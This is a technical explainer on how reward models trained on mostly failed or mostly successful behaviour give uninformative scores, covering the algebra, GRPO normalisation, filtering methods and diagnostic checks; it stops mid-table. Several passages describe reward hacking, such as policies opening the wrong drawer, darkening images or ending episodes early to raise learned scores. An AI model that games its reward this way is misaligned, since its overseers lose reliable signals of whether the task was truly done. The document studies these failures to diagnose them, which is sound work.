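# Overgeneralisation in reward models trained on mostly failed or mostly successful behaviour

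## How a reward model and an agent train each other

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an agent's behaviour, so that a training algorithm can improve the agent by raising its scores. Engineers use reward models in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. They are useful when nobody can write the goal as a formula. The method is best known for training chatbots, but engineers also use it to train robots. A reward model learns from examples labelled by people or programs, and many of those examples usually come from the agent it scores.

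This arrangement works badly when the agent's attempts nearly all fail or nearly all succeed. A reward model trained on such one-sided data may overgeneralise, giving the score that fits those attempts to behaviour the data don't cover. It may then score good and bad attempts nearly the same, so the agent can learn nothing from the scores.

The running example is a robot arm at a table with a cup, a plate and a camera. Its task is to put the cup on the plate, and each attempt, or episode, lasts a few seconds. If a programmer wrote the reward by hand, for example from the distance between cup and plate, the arm could score fairly well by pushing the cup against the plate's rim and leaving it there. People can tell at a glance whether the cup is on the plate, so it is easier to collect their judgements and fit a model to them.

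### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a loop that much later work follows. For the arm it runs like this:

1. The arm makes a batch of attempts. Its policy, the rule that turns what the camera shows into a movement, chooses every action. At the outset the policy may be random.
2. People, or a program, label some of the attempts.
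3. An optimiser fits the reward model to the labels collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour scores higher. The changed policy then makes the next batch of attempts.

The steps can overlap, and in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues they ran at the same time. Contractors watched clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds over each judgement. Their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method saves human time because the reward model scores the rest without supervision. It therefore relies on the reward model generalising from labelled to unlabelled behaviour, and problems arise when the model generalises in ways the labels do not support.

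The policy update in step 4 compares an action's score with the policy's average score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the standard form for language models, where an action is a whole answer to a prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the policy's answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. For the arm, a movement becomes more likely only if it scores above the average for the movements the arm would make in the same situation.

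### Three kinds of label

The plainest label records whether the cup ended up on the plate: y = 1 if it did, y = 0 if not. A reward model fitted to such labels is a success classifier, and its output p is the probability that a state or an episode is a success. Fitting minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the classifier gives p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when the attempt succeeded and 2.3 when it failed, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss than hesitant ones. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained such classifiers for tasks like pushing a memory card into its slot. An operator drove the robot by remote control for about five minutes and typically gathered 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The classifiers generally exceeded 95% accuracy on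 evaluation data. The policy then received a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for everything else. The design is still in use. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), a system for industrial assembly, gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, so attempts scored at 0.2 and 0.8 receive the same reward.

A progress label keeps some of that difference. An arm that lifts the cup and drops it halfway might earn 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest way to fit a model to such labels is regression, which minimises the squared difference between predicted and labelled progress. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a reward model meant for many robots and tasks, instead divides the scale into ten bins and outputs a probability for each. A label that falls between two bin centres counts partly towards each, and cross-entropy measures the error.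 The score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Bins let the model represent "either nearly done or hardly begun", where regression would push it towards a middling number.

Progress labels are easy to produce for successful demonstrations but hard to produce for other behaviour. In Robometer's training data, frame t of a demonstration T frames long gets the label t/T, the share of time elapsed. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, that labels of this sort equate achievement with the passing of time. Such labels don't work for an attempt in which a cup reaches the plate and then gets knocked off.

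Graded labels seem worth using where they are available. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fitted the same vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) to three kinds of label on simulated robot tasks: success or failure, continuous progress, and progress in five levels. Policies trained on either progress reward did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while those trained on the learned success reward did significantly worse. The true reward was also binary, so policies could learn from a binary reward, but the model had more trouble learning to predict one accurately enough. The experiment covered only three tasks in one simulator, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

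A preference comparison asks for less: which of two clips is better? To turn such answers into scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite answer and taking logarithms leaves a simpler statement:

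log [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = R(A) − R(B)

The log-odds of a preference equal the difference in summed reward. If clip A's rewards sum to 3 and clip B's to 1, the log-odds are 2 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 88%. The loss is again cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two sums together, and dropped pairs that the rater could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the right answer is.

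The formula uses only the difference between two clips' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length. A preference-trained score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that such scores are meaningful only as an ordering of items like those compared in training.

Robometer combines the three label types, with a separate head (a small output network) for each. Training for the success head gives extra weight to the rarer class, because even a successful demonstration counts as complete only in its last frame. The preference head takes both videos at once and predicts which is better, without the Bradley-Terry step. Liang and colleagues added comparisons because a failed attempt with no sensible progress label can still be ranked below a successful one.

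### On-policy data

On-policy data is behaviour produced by the current policy. The arm's own attempts are an obvious choice for labelling because they show what the arm really does, mistakes included, but whoever collects them can't control what they contain. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared sources of failure data on tabletop tasks close to the one here, such as putting a spoon on a plate and stacking cups. A person guiding the arm by hand could choose which failures to stage, but when the team ran an existing policy about 20 times per task, the mix of successes and failures depended on how the policy performed.

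The policy's behaviour determines which parts of the task the labels cover. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a toy world of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The agents mostly stayed there, as they should, so their data often contained little information about the outer room. This left the reward model's scores for the outer room largely unconstrained, and some were spuriously high.

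Labels also become less useful as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues analyse the common practice of fitting a language model's reward model once, to answers from the starting policy, and then training the policy against it for a long time. A reward model usually cannot match human judgement everywhere, so fitting it means choosing where to be accurate, and the best fit on the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit on a later policy's. This holds even with unlimited labels, provided they are all for the starting policy's answers.

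The natural remedy is to keep labelling new behaviour during training. Christiano and colleagues found that this improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. It keeps the labels close to what the policy currently does, but it doesn't make them varied. If a robot arm currently drops the cup on every attempt, all the new labels will be for dropped cups.

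### The arm that always fails and the arm that always succeeds

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a reward model has to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, both to encourage the agent to explore good behaviour it has not tried and to discourage it from exploring untried bad behaviour. The first reason corresponds to reward models trained on mostly failed behaviour, and the second to those trained on mostly successful behaviour.

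At the start of training, the arm follows a random policy. It waves about, nudges the cup and perhaps tips it over, so every success label is 0 and every progress label is close to 0. Comparisons are slightly more informative, since one failure can be less bad than another, but a rater who cares only about whether the cup is on the plate will call most pairs equal. Christiano and colleagues found a mild form of this problem in Atari games where points are rare. Often both clips in a pair earned nothing, so the simulated rater declared a tie. They reported that ties still carried useful information as long as they were not too common. With the always-failing arm, nearly all comparisons are ties. The reward model needs to score a cup on a plate correctly, but the data contain no examples of one.

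A robot arm may start with a policy copied from skilled human demonstrations, or be late in a training run that went well. It puts the cup on the plate every time, so every label is 1, and the reward model has no example of the misses it needs to score low. In robotics, reward models are more likely to start with mostly successes than mostly failures, because the large public datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. The problem is also easier to overlook, because nobody has a reason to inspect the reward model when the arm succeeds. The missing examples matter once the policy changes or someone uses the same reward model to train a different policy. Liang and colleagues observe that reward models in use often have to score failures unlike anything in their training data, including failures caused by the robot's own exploration.

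Undeserved credit can harm a policy, as one cup-stacking experiment illustrates. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained a policy on scores from the unmodified Robometer model. In one episode they examined, the model scored progress at about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. After training, the policy's success rate had fallen from 45% (nine of 20 trials) to 5% (one of 20), even though the reward also included a human's success label. Robometer's training data include failures, so the experiment does not show that one-sided data caused the error.

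### Rare true rewards and exploited reward models

Two other problems can look the same from outside, and they call for different treatment.

A reward that is sparse but correct is a different problem from a reward model that has overgeneralised from failures. Suppose a robot arm must put a cup on a plate, and a pressure sensor under the plate gives a reward of 1 when the cup stands on it and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm may collect zeros for days, and its learning curve will be as flat as if its reward model were broken, but the zeros are correct. The first time the cup lands on the plate, by luck or with help, the sensor gives a reward of 1 and the arm can learn from it. If the sensor is replaced with a success classifier fitted only to those days of failure, the first success may well score as low as everything before it. The arm with the sensor can learn through exploration alone, while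 the arm with the classifier also needs someone to label the success and refit the classifier. Leike and colleagues also separate the two cases, classing sparse rewards and poor exploration under a "reward-result gap", in which the agent can fall short even though its reward is correct.

Rewards can also be rare when the reward model's training data includes many successes and failures. Luo and colleagues trained their memory-card classifiers on hundreds of both before the policy began training, and the classifiers gave a reward only when the task was complete.

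The other problem is that a policy can exploit errors in a reward model that mostly tells good behaviour from bad. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's scores as the reward. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time; giving every attempt the same score would yield 50%, counting ties as half. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and barely changed the wrong-drawer rate.

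Training that maximises the score but penalises drifting from the initial policy has a known ideal result. Each outcome's initial frequency is multiplied by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and the frequencies are then rescaled to sum to one. In an invented example, the arm initially fumbles in 60% of attempts, for a score of 0.1; puts the wrong cup on the plate in 20%, for 0.7; and puts the right cup there in 20%, for 0.8. With β = 0.5, fumbles fall to 29%, the right cup rises to 39% and the wrong cup rises to 32%. The reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly, but the wrong cup still becomes more common because it scores much higher than the fumbles it replaces.

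An exploited reward model pushes the policy strongly, partly in the wrong direction, while one that scores all behaviour alike gives it no useful direction. The two problems can overlap. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, so the reward model barely distinguished the two outcomes. The overall figure was good because in many of the other attempts the robot had made little progress with any drawer, and those were easy to score low.

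## Why one-sided data produces one verdict, and how learning then stalls or declines

If an arm fails at every attempt, its labels are all 0, and a reward model that scores everything 0 fits them perfectly. Most of the consequences follow from simple algebra. Researchers have also measured some of them, though mostly with rewards from a correct checker instead of a learned reward model.

### The best fit to identical labels

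Take a success classifier with n labelled attempts, of which k succeeded, and suppose it has no feature that separates the successes from the failures. It can do no better than give every attempt the same score p. Its total cross-entropy loss is then

loss = −[k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)]

The slope of this loss is −k/p + (n − k)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = k/n. If 30 of 100 attempts succeeded, the best single score is 0.3. The best score is 0 if no attempts succeeded and 1 if all of them did.

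A network that can detect whether the cup is on the plate will reach a lower loss than a constant score if the data is mixed. It has no such advantage on one-sided data, however good its features are, because a constant score already minimises the loss. In practice, the output passes through a function that never quite reaches 0 or 1, so training moves the score towards one of these limits in ever smaller steps.

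A handful of successes changes this only slightly. With one success in 1,000 attempts, the best constant prediction is 0.001 and its average loss is about 0.008 per label, so even a perfect classifier could reduce the loss by only that much. With an even split, the best constant has a loss of 0.69 per label, nearly 90 times as much. A network may still learn to pick out the rare success, but doing so reduces the average loss very little. Regression on progress labels behaves similarly, since the constant that minimises squared error is the average label.

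For preference comparisons, let d be the difference between the summed rewards of two clips. A tie counts as half a vote for each, so its loss is

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

This is 0.69 at d = 0 and 1.13 at d = 2 or d = −2. The model therefore fits a dataset of only ties best when all clips have equal sums. Labels that a rater chooses by coin flip have the same effect on average. With few pairs, though, a flexible network can memorise the flips and produce meaningless differences in score.

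### Scores for behaviour outside the data

All of this concerns labelled behaviour. If no attempt ever put the cup on the plate, the loss contains no term for that outcome, and any score for it fits the data equally well. The network's architecture, its initial weights and any regularisation (a penalty or other device that favours simpler fits) then determine the score.

A classifier with a single feature shows how. It scores each attempt σ(b + wx), where x is 1 if the cup stands on the plate and 0 otherwise. In the failed attempts x is always 0, so w has no effect on how well the classifier fits the labels. Fitting them only lowers b, say to −4.6, which gives every failure a score of 0.01. A success would score σ(−4.6 + w). That is also 0.01 if w started at 0 or if weight decay (a penalty on large weights) has shrunk it to 0, but it is 0.8 if w started at 6 and nothing shrank it.

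Features that differ between failure and success can make the classifier's errors worse. Suppose instead that x measures how near the cup is to the plate, that it equals 0.5 in all the failed attempts, and that b and w both start at 0. Each training step lowers w by half as much as it lowers b. By the time failures score 0.01, b is about −3.7 and w is about −1.8. A successful attempt, with x = 1, then scores 0.004, lower than any failure in the data.

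Deep networks share many features across images of the same table, so a success that looks much like the failures seems likely to get the same score, though this isn't guaranteed. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room experiment, the reward model instead gave spuriously high scores in the unvisited room.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, found that even examples of success may not help an agent if nothing connects them to its own behaviour. In their example, the agent starts in the top left corner of a maze and the successful states lie in the bottom right. A classifier learned to distinguish those successes from the states the agent visited. When trained to convergence, it gave the agent almost no useful signal, because its boundary could fall anywhere between the two groups and every state on the agent's side could score near zero. Weight decay or early stopping made the scores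 smoother, but they increased towards the wrong places. Their remedy was a classifier that stays uncertain about unfamiliar states.

### Equal and nearly equal scores

A policy learns from advantages, which depend on the differences between scores. If four attempts all score 0.010, their average is also 0.010, so every advantage is zero and the policy gets no update from the scores.

Many methods also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the scores. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

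advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The division makes prompts with large and small score differences comparable, but it also treats accidental differences as if they were real:

| Four scores | Standard deviation | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010, 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | 0 | undefined, treated as 0 |
| 0.010, 0.011, 0.009, 0.010 | 0.0007 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 |
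| 0.50, 0.90, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.28 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 |

The last two rows have the same advantages. In the third row, the reward model's scores for the second and third attempts differ widely. In the second row, the difference is 0.002 and may come from just a shadow on the tabletop, yet the policy trains on it as strongly as on the large difference. Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this helps only if the constant is large compared with the accidental differences.

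Without the division, small differences make learning slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound scales as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores over the initial policy's own outputs. If V falls from 0.25 (an even split of 0s and 1s) to 0.0000005 (the second row of the table), the bound becomes about 80 times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps. The bound holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, because ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the differences. The paper also shows that a reward model can separate one policy's outputs well and another's hardly at all, so high accuracy on somebody else's test data doesn't guarantee that a given policy will learn.

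A weak signal can also make the policy worse. Training objectives often include a penalty for drifting from the initial policy and a bonus for varied behaviour, and neither depends on the scores. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these terms contributed to updates when language models were trained on puzzles, navigation and mathematics, with prompts sorted into six groups by the variance of their rewards. As the variance fell, the part of the update that came from the task shrank, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed constant. The penalty and bonus dominated on low-variance prompts, and the paper argues that they pushed the models towards stock reasoning that did not depend on the question.

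One experiment tested whether variance was the cause by training four models, each on one quarter of the prompts ranked by variance. Performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. This shows how a policy responds to uninformative scores from any source. The rewards came from the tasks rather than a learned reward model, so the experiment does not show how often such a model produces uninformative scores.

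*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of the amplified noise in image generators trained on the scores of two learned reward models. Similar images of the same prompt received tightly clustered scores, and dividing by that small spread turned trivial gaps into large advantages. Under one reward model the scores kept rising while the images turned unnaturally dark, and under the other the colours became oversaturated. When a reward model consistently scores dark images slightly too high, its errors add up over many updates, whereas errors that were independent from one image to the next would mostly cancel.

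Their remedy compares the images in pairs and uses each image's share of wins as its reward, which spreads the rewards between 0 and 1. It gained 5.84% overall on the team's own benchmark. But the judge must be able to tell the images apart, because arbitrary picks would also produce winners and losers.

Leaving out the division is simpler. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved quality and diversity when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry style reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Leaving it out still doesn't fully protect a policy if nearly all its scores are nearly equal, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Adam can therefore restore much of the update size that the smaller advantages removed.

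### Prompts whose answers all score alike

Group-relative training of language models offers the best measurements of how often equal scores occur. In mathematics a program typically checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group get the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers, the chance that all succeed or all fail is under 1% when p = 0.5 and 66% when p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They applied the formula to 215,608 problems that the language model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update, and with groups of 64, 17% still would not. They estimate that 11.2% would produce no update at any group size. This is probably too high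 because it counts every problem with 64 identical results, and a problem with a true success rate of 1% has about an even chance of going unsolved 64 times.

Bay and Yearick also proved that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the update from a mixed group is the group's standard deviation times the difference between two average directions, one favouring its correct answers and the other its incorrect ones. The standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G when k of G answers are correct. For eight answers, it is 0.33 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. With a checker that gives only 0 or 1, a group's answers either all get the same score, which produces no update, or are split between 0 and 1. Such a checker therefore can't produce the nearly equal scores that cause trouble with learned reward models.

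Silent groups become more common as a policy improves, since it answers more prompts correctly every time. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling to filter them out. This method discards every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding it as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *DAPO* added the changes in one fixed order, so the eight-point gain is the filter's effect on top of the others, not its effect alone.

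Discarded answers still cost computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts at one prompt before at least one has succeeded and one has failed:

1/[p(1 − p)] − 1

Getting both a success and a failure on a prompt takes an average of 3 attempts when the success rate is 0.5, about 10 when it is 0.1 and about 100 when it is 0.01. DAPO's dynamic sampling limits these attempts by moving on to other prompts, but it can still require many extra samples. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of groups had no variance in reward. Resampling removed them all and improved the results slightly, but it required 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time, and *MR-IQA-2* went back to plain GRPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also concluded that dynamic sampling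 does not guarantee better task performance. The DAPO paper reported that its model reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling, so whether the method is worthwhile seems to depend on how many groups have no variance and how much computation each sample takes.

Later methods are meant to get more training signal from hard prompts. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), DAPO's fixed group size steers training towards problems of medium difficulty, so its method gives harder prompts more samples. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages until a correct answer appears. If none does, it replaces one wrong answer with a correct one from earlier in training, if one exists. Another option is to compare each answer's reward with a fixed value instead of the group's average, so that training still discourages wrong answers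 when the whole group fails.

In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that DAPO's filter distorts learning on hard prompts. When the model solves a prompt 10% of the time and answers are sampled in groups of eight, the filter multiplies the average penalty on a wrong answer by 1.92 but barely changes the average bonus for a correct one. They conclude that the model learns to avoid particular wrong answers when it should be learning from the rare correct ones.

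The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the total weight in favour of correct answers equals the total weight against wrong ones, with or without the filter. The average penalty rises only because the filter drops wrong answers whose penalty was zero. However, when Gan and colleagues doubled the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half the answers were correct, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about five points higher than with the best other method, for both models they tested. Rare successes may therefore deserve extra weight, even if the filter doesn't create an imbalance.

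None of these methods helps much when the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a path-finding problem that it never solved. They tried a standard method and three designed for scarce rewards, which reward intermediate steps or encourage varied answers. The model never succeeded with any of the four, even after about five times as much training with two of them. The rewards for intermediate steps depended on some attempt eventually succeeding, so they were zero as well. Using a stronger model to judge the steps in one of these methods produced non-zero rewards but still no successes. Mixing in suitable easier problems got learning started.

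Filters need more care with a learned reward model. A rule that drops only groups with exactly equal scores would keep the group that scored 0.010, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.010. *RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by variance and drops the lowest, so it would remove that group if others varied more. In its main test, on four tasks, this raised average peak success by 6.9 percentage points. But if the reward model scores everything nearly alike, the ranking just keeps the groups with the noisiest scores. A checker that marks every answer wrong is probably right, but a reward model that gives every answer the same low score may have underrated a good one, so it is worth inspecting a sample of the groups the filter removes.

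### Constant scores and episode length

An agent that receives a reward at every step can learn the wrong behaviour from a constant score, because the rewards add up over longer episodes. Li and colleagues describe a common design in which the reward at each step is log p, where p is the success classifier's score. If p is 0.01 everywhere, each step's reward is about −4.6, which adds up to about −460 over 100 steps but only −23 over 5. If the episode ends when the cup falls off the table, the arm gets the highest total reward by knocking it off at once.

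| Score at every step | Reward per step | Total over 5 steps | Total over 100 steps | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | log p | −23 | −460 | ending early |
| p = 0.01 | p | 0.05 | 1 | delay |
| p = 0.99 | log p | −0.05 | −1 | ending early |
| p = 0.99 | p | 4.95 | 99 | delay |

Whether the reward favours short or long episodes depends on its formula, not on whether the data were mostly failures or mostly successes. Log p favours short episodes because it is never positive, and p favours long ones because it is never negative. An arm rewarded with p might hold the cup above the plate indefinitely if putting it down would end the episode. The effect is harder to predict for a preference-trained model. Ties between clips of equal length don't determine the level of its scores, so its constant score may be positive or negative.

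Recognising success at the end may not be enough to fix this. Suppose the classifier improves, so that a cup on the plate earns a reward close to 0, but the 99 steps before it still earn −4.6 each. A successful attempt of 100 steps then totals −456, far worse than the −23 for knocking the cup off the table after 5 steps. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With a discount of 1% per step, 100 steps at p = 0.01 total about −292 and 5 steps about −23.

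These results are derived by arithmetic, not measured, and they hold only if the agent can change how long an episode lasts. If every episode has the same length, a constant reward adds the same total to each and doesn't change which behaviour scores best. If success is the only way to end an episode, a constant penalty only encourages the agent to finish quickly. Most language-model training avoids this effect because it scores each answer once, whatever its length.

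### How the loop locks in

When the always-failing arm drops the cup again, the new label matches the reward model's prediction of failure. Refitting the reward model changes almost nothing because its loss is already close to zero, and the policy barely changes because all its attempts get similar scores. Both can remain nearly unchanged indefinitely, even though the reward model would misjudge a success.

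The same loop has a safeguard when the arm always succeeds. If noise or a regularising term pushes the policy away from what works, the arm starts to miss the plate, and the misses turn up in the next batch for labelling. The correction comes only after the policy has got worse, and it doesn't come at all if the team has stopped collecting labels.

A learner can also get stuck after seeing both outcomes. Suppose the arm can grip the cup by the handle, which works 60% of the time, or by the rim, which works 30% of the time. It tries each grip once, then always uses the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the handle fails and the rim succeeds. The rim's average then stays above the handle's average of 0, so the arm keeps using the worse grip and never tries the handle again, which is how it would get the data to correct the mistake.

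Statisticians and economists have studied this problem for decades under the name of incomplete learning. Much of the work concerns certainty-equivalent control, in which a controller estimates an unknown quantity and then acts as if the estimate were correct. *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) gave an early example in which such a controller can fail to learn the truth. In this kind of problem, the controller repeatedly chooses an input to bring a noisy response close to a target, and uses least squares to estimate how strongly the response depends on the input. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) explains that the inputs in Lai and Robbins's example could settle at the edge of the permitted range when the correct input lay elsewhere.

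Keskin and Zeevi proved that the edge isn't essential. In their basic model the response to an input x is

y = θx + noise

where θ is fixed and unknown, and the noise is normally distributed. The controller estimates θ by least squares and sets the next input by a rule that rises or falls steadily with the estimate, with a slope bounded away from both zero and infinity. For some value ζ of the estimate, the rule gives an input of zero. The response is then pure noise, which carries no information about θ, and the estimate stops changing. The theorem states that if ζ differs from θ and the controller may estimate any real number, the estimate converges to ζ with positive probability. As the input approaches zero, each observation contains less information, so the estimate has less chance of moving away.

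In a simulation with θ = 2.5 and an input equal to the estimate minus 1, about 20% of 2,000 runs converged to an estimate of 1, where the input is zero, and were still there after 30,000 rounds. About the same share got stuck when θ varied within limits. Small deliberate variations in the input can prevent this. The estimate converges to θ with probability 1 if the permitted range of estimates contains no value at which the input becomes zero.

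In the online retail example in *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), an agent that bids nothing for advertising receives no clicks, so it learns nothing about how customers would respond to a bid. A single positive bid gives it enough information to get out of this state.

Learning can remain incomplete even when a decision maker cares about the future. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) showed that for some decision makers it is optimal never to learn the truth, because they would have to give up more to get the information than it is worth to them. McLennan and a co-author found that agents can fall into learning traps even when they account for the value of experimentation, provided they give the future little enough weight.

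These theorems don't cover a neural reward model trained alongside a policy that changes gradually and chooses partly at random. They apply to the robot arm only by analogy, with dropping the cup corresponding to the zero input. The analogy is imperfect because a random policy may eventually succeed by luck, and a labelled success would then supply the missing information. In practice, though, a policy tends to become less random as it trains.

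Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, worked out what this does to the policy's own ability to correct itself. Suppose a flawed action lowers the chance of success by r, and the policy chooses it with probability q. The policy's average is then qr lower than it would be without the action, which makes the action's advantage −r(1 − q). Multiplying by how often the policy takes the action gives the total correction:

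expected correction = −qr(1 − q)

For r = 0.3, this is −0.075 at q = 0.5 but only −0.003 at q = 0.99. Once the policy takes the flawed action almost every time, it takes few other actions to compare it with.

Other updates can then overwhelm the correction. In experiments on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Liu and colleagues found that an update for one action also changed the probability of similar actions in similar situations, so rewarding a good action could strengthen a bad one that resembled it. Some pointless repetitions became more entrenched during training even though they appeared more often in failed attempts. Those agents received correct rewards for success and failure. If a reward model instead scores the flawed action and its alternatives alike, r is effectively zero and there is no correction at any value of q.

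## How to tell whether a reward model still discriminates

A reward model that gives every input the same score can still have a low training loss if nearly all its training data are failures or nearly all are successes. It can also have high accuracy if the test data have the same imbalance. Five checks give better evidence of whether the model separates good behaviour from bad. It makes sense to start with those that take the least work, which use labels and scores that training already produces. The check that takes the most work involves training a new policy from scratch.

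### Label shares and the spread of scores

One check that takes only minutes is to count the success and failure labels in recent data. If none of the arm's last 300 attempts succeeded, its true success rate is probably below 1%, and the reward model has no successes from those attempts to contrast with the failures. The labels should be counted separately for each task, because an arm that always gets the cup onto the plate but never gets it into a drawer may have an overall success rate near 50%, yet a reward model could fit every label just by telling the two tasks apart.

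For preference comparisons, the share of ties is more informative than how often each position wins. The order of the two clips in a pair is arbitrary, so each position wins about half the time whatever the clips show. Roughly grading about 50 clips is also informative, because it reveals whether they all show behaviour of similar quality.

A reward model's scores are better evidence of whether it can still tell success from failure than the balance of its training labels. Skewed labels are a warning sign, but earlier data may contain the missing outcome, and a reward model built on a large pretrained network may score that outcome correctly without any examples from this robot.

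The spread check measures the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the policy's recent attempts at one task. This figure needs a reference value because it depends on the scale of the scores. One option is the standard deviation of the same model's scores on episodes of widely varying quality. If it is 0.001 on the policy's attempts and 0.3 on the varied episodes, the reward model still discriminates, and the policy's attempts are probably much alike. If both figures are near 0.001, the reward model is giving nearly the same score to episodes regardless of their quality.

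Razin and colleagues tested how well the spread of a reward model's scores predicts learning. They put several reward models on a common scale and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each, using another, high-quality reward model as the "true" reward. The variance of the scores over the initial policy's answers correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training score after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Accuracy on answers from other models correlated negatively with both. This was partly due to one reward model that the team had built to rank every pair correctly but with small differences in score. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly.

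A wide spread doesn't show that the scores are right. In a test of publicly available reward models, the score from the model with the widest spread rose the most, but that model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Spread can also come from shadows or camera shake. Scoring the same episode several times, with slightly different cropping or brightness, gives a noise level to compare the spread against.

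### A probe set

A probe set is a fixed set of episodes of known, varied quality that stays out of training. It allows a direct comparison between scores and true quality, but the choice of measure matters. Suppose someone assembles 20 of the arm's episodes, of which only one is a success, and scores them with three invented reward models:

| Episodes | What happens | True quality | Constant model | Graded model | Compressed model |
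|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The arm never moves the cup | 0 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 6 | It lifts the cup and drops it | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.021 |
| 5 | It leaves the cup leaning on the plate's rim | 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| 1 | It puts the cup on the plate | 1 | 0.020 | 0.90 | 0.023 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success, the constant model is right about all 19 failures and wrong about the one success, which makes it 95% accurate. The graded model is only 75% accurate because it puts the five leaning cups above the threshold. Other measures give a more useful picture:

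| Measure | Constant model | Graded model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 75% | 95% |
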